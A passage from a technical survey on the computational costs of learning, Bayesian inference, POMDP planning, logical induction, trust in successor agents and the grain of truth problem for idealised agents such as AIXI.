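| Pessiland | NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Predict most sources that an efficient process would choose |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Fail on pseudorandom sources |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Fail on pseudorandom sources |

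Public-key encryption lets two people communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. Websites use it to protect purchases, so everyone who shops online relies on the unproven assumption that we live in Cryptomania.

Pessiland got its name because it seems to combine the disadvantages of the others, with hard problems but without the cryptography they might have made possible. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest calling it "Learnabilica" instead, because so many learning tasks would be easy there. They write that weather forecasts would be extremely precise. Any randomness in the weather would still limit that precision, and it isn't known whether the predictor would work for *every* efficient source in Pessiland. Hirahara and Nanashima leave open whether an efficient predictor would give an efficient AIXI, because AIXI also has to solve optimisation problems, which might remain hard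 in Pessiland.

### Learning labels without predicting the sequence

Some learning is possible in all five worlds. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that sees a sequence of objects $X_1, \ldots, X_T$ and has to label each one 0 or 1 before seeing its true label. An unknown process generates the objects, and each may depend on all the earlier ones. The labels come from an unknown function that is fixed before the process starts and belongs to a known class. The learner doesn't have to predict the objects themselves.

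The VC dimension $d$ of the class measures its difficulty. It is the largest number of objects that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For the rule "label a number 1 if it is above some threshold", $d$ is 1, because no threshold gives the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0. When objects are independent, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. When an adversary chooses the objects, even thresholds can't be learned, because the adversary can keep choosing numbers in the range where the learner is still unsure.

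Voitovych and colleagues assume instead that some program can sample the first $T$ objects in time $p(T)$, where $p$ is a polynomial the learner knows. They use a universal simulator, which chooses a program at random and runs it for a limited time. Because of dominance, anything the real process does with reasonable probability also occurs in the simulator with a probability not too much smaller. Before the real sequence begins, the learner draws simulated objects, lists all the ways functions in the class could label them, and constructs one candidate function for each labelling. One of the candidates will probably agree with the true function on nearly all the real objects too, and the learner finds it by giving more weight to candidates that have made fewer errors.

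The expected number of errors is at most of order

$$d\log T + d\cdot 2^{K^p + 2\log K^p},$$

where $K^p$ is the length of the shortest program that samples the process within the time limit. The learner takes time polynomial in $T^d$ and $p(T)$, not counting a subroutine that finds a function in the class consistent with given labels. It doesn't need to know the process, and the result holds whether or not one-way functions exist.

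The second term does not grow with $T$, so the error rate eventually goes to zero. But the term is exponential in the length of the program, and for a 20-bit process it is about 400 million times $d$. Voitovych and colleagues note that a learner with time exponential in $T$ could reduce it to about $d \cdot K^p$, which is $20d$ for the same process.

Thresholds show why a term this large can't be dropped for efficient learners. Suppose a secure generator outputs the binary digits of the unknown threshold, and the process has the seed. Each new number is the midpoint of the range that still contains the threshold, so its label reveals the next digit. An efficient learner can't guess these digits better than chance, so it makes about 8,192 errors in the first 16,384 rounds. This agrees with the theorem, since with a 128-bit seed the second term is more than $2^{128}$ and the bound isn't useful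 until $T$ is extremely large.

Sampling from the universal simulator is easy, but sampling a continuation of the sequence observed so far (conditional sampling) is the same problem as universal extrapolation. For example, one can produce a typical output of a pseudorandom generator by picking a seed and running the generator, but continuing a given output requires finding the seed. Voitovych and colleagues prove that with conditional sampling, the learner could run in time polynomial in both $T$ and $d$ (again with a subroutine that fits functions to labels) and could cope with labels that no function in the class fits perfectly. Without conditional sampling, learning from such labels is impossible even for thresholds, however much time the learner takes, because some processes force errors at a constant rate. For some structured processes, such as linear systems with random noise, they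 show how to build a simulator that allows efficient conditional sampling, which gives the learner both advantages without any assumption about one-way functions.

### Quantum sources

*Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa, 2026) extends the question to sources that produce quantum systems. Measuring a quantum system can disturb it. Later systems may also be entangled with earlier ones, so a complete description of each system on its own would still omit their correlations. The learner receives past measurement results and a single copy of what remains of the past systems. It must produce a joint state that reproduces the next measurement result and the next system, including their correlations with the past.

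With unlimited computation, $O(s/(\varepsilon^2\delta))$ rounds are enough, which matches the classical bound. Here $s$ is the length of a program that outputs a circuit for preparing the source. The number of rounds doesn't depend on how many qubits arrive per round.

For efficient learners, one-way puzzles take the place of one-way functions. An efficient quantum process generates a puzzle together with a valid answer, but no efficient quantum algorithm can find a valid answer from the puzzle alone, at least for infinitely many sizes. Unlike with a one-way function, checking an answer may also be hard. Hiroka and colleagues prove that if such puzzles exist, no quantum polynomial-time algorithm can solve the prediction problem on average from a polynomial number of rounds. Whether the converse holds is unknown. For a simpler problem, in which the learner sees and predicts only measurement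 results, they prove that prediction from close to the optimal number of rounds is hard on average if and only if one-way puzzles exist.

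## How hard are inference and planning when the model is already given?

An agent that starts with a correct and complete model of its environment still has to work out what its observations imply (inference) and what to do about them (planning). If the model and the horizon are finite, both tasks are computable, unlike AIXI. They are very hard in the worst case, but many models have structure that makes them easy.

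### Exact inference

A Bayesian network is a compact way to write down a probability distribution over many variables. It is a graph in which arrows lead into each variable from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The full distribution of 100 yes/no variables has $2^{100}$ entries, but a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 800.

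Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing a single probability from such a network is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Take

$$(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) \text{ and } (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or } x_3).$$

The network has three fair coins for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, a node for each condition that is true exactly when the condition holds, and a final node $A$ that is true when both conditions hold. If $x_1$ is true, $x_3$ must be true and $x_2$ can be either. If $x_1$ is false, $x_2$ must be true and $x_3$ can be either. So four of the eight ways the coins can land make the formula true, and the probability of $A$ is 4/8. With $n$ coins, it is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$. Deciding whether it exceeds zero is the satisfiability problem, so with three alternatives per condition, a fast algorithm for inference would solve 3SAT. (With many conditions, the table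 for $A$ would be exponentially large, so a chain of nodes combines them two at a time.)

Computing the exact probability means counting the solutions, which can be harder than finding out whether any exist. When each condition has only two alternatives, as here, a fast algorithm can decide whether a solution exists. But Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions of such formulas is as hard as counting those of any formula. The matching class of yes/no problems is PP, which includes the question of whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. PP contains NP and lies within PSPACE, so nobody has proved that its hardest problems lack fast algorithms.

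### Approximate inference

Without any observations, it is easy to get a rough estimate by simulating the network. Counting how often $A$ is true in 10,000 simulations gives its probability to within 0.01 about 95% of the time, however many variables there are. But this can't distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny one. Making that distinction is NP-hard, and an estimate within a factor of two of the true probability would make it, so guaranteeing such an estimate is also NP-hard.

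Observations make even rough estimates hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2. Suppose we had an algorithm that could do this, and used it to estimate the probability of $x_1$ given that $A$ is true. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the real probability is above 0, so some solution has $x_1$ true. If the estimate is below 1/2, some solution has $x_1$ false. We fix $x_1$ to that value and repeat the process for $x_2$. After $n$ estimates we have a solution, if one exists. In the example, the probability of $x_1$ given $A$ is exactly 1/2, so either value works. If we fix $x_1$ as true, the probability of $x_3$ becomes 1, and the estimate has to be above 1/2.

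Simulation fails here because it has to produce the observation by chance. If a formula with 100 variables has one solution, that takes about $10^{30}$ attempts.

According to *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997), the hardness result applies to networks whose tables may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, as those of the logical nodes above do. For networks without such probabilities, the paper gives an efficient randomised algorithm that simulates the unobserved variables and weights each run by how probable it makes the observations. If the probability of an observation always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the weights differ by at most a factor of 9, and a moderate number of runs gives a good average. With 20 such observations the factor can reach $9^{20}$, about $10^{19}$, so the guarantee is useful only when there are few observations.

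### Treewidth

Inference is also easy when the variables form a chain, each depending only on the one before. To find the distribution of the hundredth yes/no variable, one computes the distribution of the second from the first, then the third from the second, and so on, in about 400 multiplications. A network with many loops requires tables that cover several variables at once, and treewidth measures how large these tables have to be. A chain has treewidth 1. Inference in a network of $n$ yes/no variables with treewidth $w$ takes about $n \cdot 2^{w+1}$ steps. For 1,000 variables, that is about two million steps if $w$ is 10 and about $2 \times 10^{21}$ if $w$ is 60.

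A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $n$ is the input size, $k$ measures some feature of the input, $f$ can be any computable function, and $c$ doesn't depend on $k$. Any faster-than-polynomial growth then comes from $k$ alone. An algorithm that takes $n^k$ steps doesn't qualify, and with $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$ it would need $10^{30}$ steps. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018) illustrates the idea with the travelling salesperson problem of finding a short route through a set of cities. The problem is NP-hard in general, but trivial if the cities lie on a circle and fairly easy if only a few lie inside it.

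Low treewidth doesn't help with every question about a network. Finding the most probable values of *some* of the variables requires adding up probabilities over all the others. Park and Darwiche (2004) proved in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* that this problem is NP-complete even in networks without loops, where computing a probability is easy. In general it is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP-style guess can solve if a device for PP problems can check it. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) applies parameterised analysis to a different task, deciding whether any causal model fits a given set of statements.

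### The dispute over Bayesian models of cognition

Many cognitive scientists model perception, language and the understanding of other people as Bayesian inference. Critics object that no brain could solve NP-hard problems in the time available, and defenders usually reply that brains only approximate the answers.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, argued that this reply is not enough. Their example is the problem of finding the most probable explanation, which is the combination of hypotheses with the highest probability given the observations. This problem is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest. Even finding a combination whose probability is at least $q$ is NP-hard, for any $q$ between 0 and 1.

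Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximation algorithms often run fast and perform well. They attribute this to the algorithms being used on networks that suit them, whereas the psychological model covers every possible network. A modeller should therefore specify which networks people actually have to deal with and prove that inference on those is easy, for example because their treewidth is low. But exact inference is then feasible too, so restricting the networks, rather than approximating, is what makes inference tractable.

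Such a restriction can also limit what the model explains. *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?* (2012) makes this point about predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its errors. If the brain's causal models are simple, the theory's heuristics may work, but then the theory may cover only low-level perception. Working out what someone else is thinking seems to need complex models, where these heuristics can get stuck on an explanation arbitrarily far from the best one.

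These hardness results are all worst-case, so they don't show that everyday inputs are hard. Kwisthout and colleagues can accept this, since they only ask modellers to identify the easy inputs. A stronger reply is that approximation can make more inputs easy. Dagum and Luby's algorithm works without any limit on treewidth. Kwisthout himself later showed (2015) that if one explanation is much more probable than the rest, a randomised algorithm can sometimes find it even when treewidth is high. For example, an explanation with a probability of 0.7 given the observations will almost certainly be the most common among 100 random samples, provided that one can draw such samples. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a post from a Princeton research group, adds that under reasonable assumptions, an algorithm can efficiently sample some distributions even though it can't efficiently compute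 their probabilities.

Kwisthout also proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, several other kinds of approximation can't be efficient at high treewidth. Brunner and colleagues now treat that hypothesis as false, so the theorem no longer supports that conclusion. A similar result may follow from their weaker conjecture, but someone would have to redo the proof. The NP-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis.

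Some cognitive scientists instead treat a particular sampling algorithm as the theory and expect people to make the same errors as the algorithm. Hardness theorems don't count against such a theory, but it predicts that people come close to Bayes's rule only where the algorithm does.

### Planning with a deadline

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the current state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation that gives some evidence about the state. In a standard example, a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Suppose that each time the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After hearing it on the left twice, the agent should believe the tiger is on the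 left with probability $0.85^2/(0.85^2 + 0.15^2)$, or about 0.97. It then has to decide whether to open the right-hand door or listen again.

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given expected reward. NEXP is like NP, but the proofs of a "yes" may be exponentially long. An undecidable problem is a yes/no problem that no algorithm can solve. "Unary" means that a horizon of 50 steps counts as 50 symbols of input.

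| Agent | Horizon | Class | Is a polynomial-time algorithm ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, sees the state | finite (unary), or infinite with discounted or average reward | P-complete | No, such algorithms exist |
| One, sees nothing | finite (unary) | NP-complete | If P ≠ NP |
| One, sees part of the state | finite (unary) | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |
| One, sees part of the state | infinite, discounted | undecidable, but a program can compute the best value to any accuracy | Yes, for the exact question |
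| One, sees part of the state | infinite, undiscounted | undecidable, even approximately | Yes |
| Two or more with a shared goal and separate observations | finite, shorter than the number of states | NEXP-complete | Yes |

The first and third rows come from Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). The first row's result depends heavily on how the problem is written down. If the horizon is written in binary, a million steps take only 20 digits, and Nikhil Balaji and colleagues proved in 2019 that planning is then EXP-complete even when the agent sees everything. The first row's result also assumes that the input lists every state. An environment with 50 yes/no features has about $10^{15}$ states but may have a very short description. In *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* (1994), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that running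 a network of queues optimally is EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Partial observability makes planning hard because a single policy has to work for several possibilities at once. The earlier formula can be turned into a game in which a coin flip secretly picks one of the two conditions, and the agent declares $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ true or false in turn. The agent gets a reward of 1 once a choice satisfies the secret condition. It could always win if it knew the condition, but since it doesn't, it is certain to win only if its choices satisfy both. Some policy therefore has an expected reward of 1 exactly when the formula has a solution. If chance sets every second variable and the agent sees the result, the question becomes whether there is a value of $x_1$ such that for every value of $x_2$ there is a value of $x_3$, and so on, that makes the formula true. This is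 the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Only the secret condition is hidden in this game, so the game can also be described as a list of fully visible environments, one per condition, with a prior over which one is real. AIXI faces the same problem if a short list of simple, fast environments replaces its infinite set of programs. Planning for such a list is therefore PSPACE-complete even when each environment on it is easy to plan in. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) reports that planning is also PSPACE-complete for an agent that has no prior and wants the best result in the worst environment on the list.

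With two actions and two observations, each step has four possible combinations, so there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible histories after 50 steps. A program can still calculate the best expected reward with little memory by going through the histories one at a time, so the problem is in PSPACE. Writing out the policy can take far more space. Even a policy that never randomises may need a separate entry for each of about $2^{50}$ sequences of observations.

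Finding a nearly optimal policy can also be hard. If the game uses a 3SAT formula and the agent makes all the choices, the agent's chance of winning is the fraction of conditions that its choices satisfy. By Håstad's theorem, it is then NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above seven eighths of the best possible reward. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best. Some of its results are unconditional, while others depend on assumptions such as P differing from PSPACE.

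### Planning without a deadline

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, explain that, by this result, no algorithm can compute the highest probability of ever reaching a target, or even estimate it to within 1/3.

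The proof is about an agent that sees nothing, so its plan is just a sequence of actions. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, explains three versions. In the one by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, the actions spell out a supposed record of a computation, and the environment checks the record by flipping coins. Its few states can't store the numbers in the record, but they can compare two numbers $i$ and $j$ using events with these probabilities:

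$$2^{-2i} + 2^{-2j} \quad\text{and}\quad 2 \cdot 2^{-(i+j)}.$$

The first is the chance of $2i$ heads in a row plus the chance of $2j$ heads in a row, and the second is twice the chance of $i+j$ heads in a row. They are equal if $i = j$, and otherwise the first is at least 1.25 times the second. By repeating such tests, the environment can make a correct record far more likely to reach the target than a false one. A good plan then exists only if the computation halts.

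The problem can be undecidable even in a small, fixed environment. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2024) constructs such an environment with seven states and five actions, where only the agent's starting belief varies. A program can still approximate the best probability from below, since every plan it finds gives a lower bound, so the value is limit computable, like Solomonoff's $M$.

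Discounting makes the problem much easier because, as with AIMU, a program can ignore the distant future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, all rewards after the first 66 steps add up to less than 0.01. A program may still have to consider $4^{66}$ histories. Discounting helps less for an agent that cares about its worst outcomes. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that no program can decide whether such an agent can get an average reward above zero over, say, the worst half of outcomes. Discounting never shrinks a late reward to zero, so the answer still depends on how likely the agent is ever to reach a target.

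### Restrictions that make planning easier

Fijalkow and colleagues identify a broad class of POMDPs in which a program *can* approximate the probability of reaching a target to any accuracy. In these POMDPs, the old state, the action and the observation determine the new state, so an agent that once knows the state never loses track of it. The class includes the tiger problem, if opening a door ends the game, and a finite list of visible environments with a prior. Roughly, if the agent stays long enough in one part of such an environment, either it learns which environments are still possible, or they behave identically there and only finitely many beliefs can arise. A finite version of AIXI therefore avoids the undecidability but not the PSPACE-hardness.

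Planning can remain hard even when the agent occasionally sees the full state. Bovy and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard if the agent sees the state with probability ½ at each step and otherwise sees nothing, and PSPACE-hard if the agent also gets ordinary observations. Their proofs are about whether the agent can avoid every possible loss, including in the unlikely case that it never sees the state. Over 50 steps, that case has a probability of about $10^{-15}$, so the proofs don't show that it is hard to find a policy that is good enough in practice.

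A short horizon also helps. With two actions and two observations, there are only 1,024 histories after five steps, but with ten of each there are $10^{10}$. The number of histories is the number of action-observation pairs raised to the power of the horizon, so enumerating them takes polynomial time for any fixed horizon but is not a fixed-parameter tractable method.

Another option is to limit the agent's memory. If the agent can use only its latest observation and the time, planning in a general POMDP drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete, according to Bovy and colleagues. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) gives the same class for deciding whether a policy with little memory can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The best policy with limited memory may be much worse than the best policy overall. In the tiger problem,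 for example, the agent could no longer count how often it has heard the tiger on each side.

Limiting the size of the plan has a similar effect when an environment has a compact description. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998), Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove that finding a small plan is often NP^PP-complete, like Park and Darwiche's inference problem. In both problems, an algorithm must choose values for some variables that give a good result on average over the rest.

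### Several agents with a shared goal

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies teams whose members share a reward but receive separate observations. Planning for two such agents is NEXP-complete, even if their observations together always reveal the state. P is known to differ from NEXP, so this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproved assumption.

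The proof uses a puzzle in which neighbouring tiles on a huge board have to match. Each agent receives the coordinates of one square and has to name a tile for it without knowing the other agent's square. They lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't match for neighbouring squares. To be sure of avoiding this loss, they must agree on a tiling of the entire board beforehand. With 20-bit coordinates, the board has about $10^{12}$ squares, though the puzzle's description is very short.

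If these agents could share every observation without penalty, they would act like a single agent that sees the state, and planning would take polynomial time. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) considers less drastic restrictions and identifies classes of problems between P and NEXP. These include some goal-directed tasks for which planning takes polynomial time because no agent's actions affect what happens to the others. In the classes studied, letting the agents send messages that carry a penalty could improve the team's performance but did not reduce the worst-case complexity of planning.

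## What does it cost to reason about mathematics, oneself and other agents?

A planner with a perfect model may still not know what the model implies, because working it out can take longer than the planner has. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty. Similar difficulties arise when an agent has to trust its own future conclusions, or predict other agents that are trying to predict it. In each case an exact answer would have to take itself into account, and attempts to compute it tend to run into contradictions. Theorists avoid many of these contradictions with fixed points, which are sets of beliefs or strategies that stay the same when everyone reacts to them. These often exist, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation.

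### Why an ordinary Bayesian knows every theorem

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, then every true or false statement logically implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, whatever a statement implies is at least as probable as the statement. So a Bayesian who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain about the digit, without having calculated it. The usual argument for these laws is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is sure to lose, known as a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can offer such bets to anyone who hasn't.

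Logicians call probabilities coherent if they obey the laws of probability and give 1 to every theorem and 0 to every statement that has a disproof. No program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic, even to two decimal places. Suppose one could. Gödel's methods provide a sentence $G$ which states that the program's output for $G$ is below 0.5. If the output is below 0.5, a record of the program's run proves $G$, so the output should have been 1. Otherwise the record disproves $G$, so the output should have been 0.

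Coherent probabilities can still be limit computable, and Abram Demski published a method for approximating some in 2012. They can't be limit computable if they must also meet a condition that Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. It requires a reasoner's belief in a general statement, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", to approach certainty as the reasoner sees more and more cases hold. Coherent probabilities that meet this condition give 1 to every true statement of this kind, including "program $p$ never halts" whenever that is true. They therefore also treat a halting oracle's answers as certain, so the argument about $G$ works even against a program with such an oracle. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that considerably weakening coherence doesn't help if the reasoner must also avoid extreme beliefs that have no basis in proof.

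### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues drop Gaifman's demand and weaken the Dutch book argument, so that the reasoner only has to be safe from bookmakers who run in polynomial time. They describe the reasoner as a market with a share for every sentence of arithmetic:

- A theorem prover adds to a finite list of proven sentences each day.
- A share in a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on day $n$ is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day.
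- A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The strategy states how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, and it must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can only change the order slightly.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. To measure these, one values its shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the theorems proven so far.

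A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day once the proof has appeared, so this market isn't a logical inductor. Traders can also profit without knowing what is true. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents, and one of them is sure to be worth \$1.

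The algorithm sets each day's prices as follows:

1. List all polynomial-time traders in some order and take the first $n$.
2. For each trader $k$ and each budget of $b$ dollars, scale down the trader's orders so that it can never lose more than $b$.
3. Multiply these orders by $2^{-k-b}$ and add them all up, which gives a single combined trader.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.

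Over all days, the combined trader gains at most $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$ dollar. If some trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted versions would too. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains, and the budgets and weights would limit the other traders' combined losses to at most \$2. The combined trader's gains would then also be unlimited, which contradicts the \$1 limit.

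The prices in step 4 always exist. Suitable prices can be found by considering a rule that raises the price of every share the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of every share it would sell, keeping all prices between \$0 and \$1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost \$1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these.

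Requiring continuous trading strategies also resolves paradoxes. The sentence "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 80 cents" is true and worth buying at 70 cents, but false and worth selling at 90 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would be stable. With continuous strategies, a stable price exists, and as $n$ grows it gets so close to 80 cents that no trader can profit from knowing whether it is above or below that value.

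### What logical induction guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices converge and that the limiting prices are coherent. More usefully, a logical inductor learns patterns before the theorem prover can confirm them. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but arithmetic can't prove this for all inputs at once. As $n$ grows, the price on day $n$ of "on input $n$, the output is 0, 1 or 2" approaches \$1, even if running the program on input $n$ would take far more than $n$ days. If the price didn't approach \$1, a trader could keep buying these sentences cheaply and profit when they were proved.

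For digits of π too distant to calculate in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. This assumes that no efficient method can select digits among which 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten. The assumption is plausible but unproved, much like the existence of pseudorandom generators.

All these guarantees apply only in the limit. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion guarantees nothing about how good the prices are in the first billion days.

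There is also no computable limit on how long convergence takes. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every threshold below \$1, a day after which the sentence's price stays above the threshold. One could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching both for a proof and for a threshold that the price fails to stay above after the calculated day. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than \$1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, so no program can calculate these days. This applies to all logical inductors, however much time they use each day. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how the time spent each day affects the speed of convergence in other respects.

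### Is there an efficient version?

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" but don't specify it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices. If the traders deal in 40 sentences and prices are in whole cents, there are $101^{40}$, or about $10^{80}$, possible price lists for a single day. Keeping traders within their budgets also requires finding the worst truth assignment consistent with the theorems so far, which is a satisfiability problem. Wyeth (2025) remarks in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the leading proposals of this kind are claimed to beat all polynomial-time heuristics but take exponential time themselves.

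Some of this slowness is unavoidable, since no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time. Suppose one did, and consider the sentences "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents". A polynomial-time trader could run the market's algorithm, find out whether the price will be below 50 cents, and place a fixed order to buy one share if so and sell one if not. A fixed order counts as continuous because it doesn't depend on prices. The trader would gain at least 50 cents on each bet. By waiting for the theorem prover to settle each bet before making the next, it would never risk more than a dollar, so it would exploit the market. This proof needs no unproved assumption, and it resembles Legg's argument about predictors, with the trader as the adversary.

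The argument still allows an inductor that is only slightly slower than its traders. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that replacing polynomial-time traders with, say, linear-time ones gives a weaker but faster inductor. They suggest limiting its domain and using standard approximation methods to find roughly stable prices, but experiments would have to show whether the result reasons well.

In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer came closer to an efficient theory for agents that face a sequence of decisions. Their agent keeps testing every efficient hypothesis about how to act and follows those that lead to the rewards they predict. It needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it tests. However, it doesn't assign coherent probabilities to sentences, so it solves a different problem.

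In the comments on *Embedded World-Models*, a post about agents that are part of their environment, one reader doubts that a slower, ideal reasoner can guide the design of practical agents. The reader argues that a single polynomial-time strategy can already do any reasoning that fits within polynomial time, so the ideal describes only the extra benefit of comparing all such strategies, which no practical agent can do. Another commenter replies that a cut-down version of the ideal search works well in chess, but this doesn't show that a cut-down logical inductor would.

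### Trusting a successor

An agent that builds a more capable successor, or improves itself, can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need the successor. The agent has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, as Deep Blue's designers trusted the program to find good moves they couldn't have found themselves. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that authors can't predict exactly what characters much smarter than themselves would do. Soares and Fallenstein made it part of MIRI's early programme.

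An agent might try to base its trust in a successor on proof. Suppose the agent acts only if it can prove in a formal system $T$ that the action is safe, and the successor follows the same rule, also using $T$, but has more time to look for proofs. To approve the successor without listing its future actions, the agent has to prove that whenever $T$ proves an action is safe, the action really is safe.

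Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, rules this out. It states that if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. So $T$ can prove that a proof of $\varphi$ would be correct only if it can prove $\varphi$ itself. When $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", proving this would mean proving that $T$ never proves 0 = 1, and so that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

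Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An agent can avoid it by using a stronger system than its successor uses. Adding to $T$ the assumption that everything $T$ proves is true gives a system $T_1$, and an agent using $T_1$ can trust a successor that uses $T$. Repeating this gives $T_2$, $T_3$ and so on. But an agent that starts with $T_{100}$ can approve a chain of at most 100 successors by this method, each using a weaker system than the last. More computing time wouldn't help, because the obstacle is a limit on what $T$ can prove at all.

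Logical inductors can trust their future beliefs because this trust comes from experience and is only approximate. Roughly, a logical inductor's probability for a sentence, conditional on it later considering the sentence more than 95% likely, is at least 95% in the limit. The inductor can still make exceptions for paradoxical sentences, such as "my future probability for this sentence will be below 50%". Given that this future probability will be 50% or more, the inductor correctly considers the sentence almost certainly false.

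This kind of trust covers the same reasoner's later beliefs, but not its actions or a successor with a different design. Wyeth describes an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of assuming that it will control them. The agent wants to reach another island and can swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to drown. If it isn't confident that it will choose to swim, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that plans all its future actions doesn't have this problem, but it can't take into account that, for example, radiation might damage its hardware and change what it does. Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust makes a self-predicting agent nearly optimal, but he has since marked the theorem as broken.

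### The grain of truth problem

Other agents that are equally capable and are also trying to predict one's actions are harder to predict than one's future self. A Bayesian player learns to predict its opponents if its prior gives some weight to the strategies they actually use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer said that such a prior contains a grain of truth. They proved in 1993 that if every player in a repeated game has such a prior, play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

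This can be easy for small classes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round, and each is tempted to defect. Suppose a player believes that its opponent will cooperate until some unknown round or until the player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The player only has to choose when to defect first, if ever, so its best response belongs to the same class.

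AIXI's class of hypotheses is far larger but has no grain of truth. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and as far as anyone knows, an environment that contains another AIXI isn't one of them. Adding AIXI to the class creates a new agent with a larger class, which doesn't include the new agent either. Several impossibility theorems suggested that this problem might have no interesting solution.

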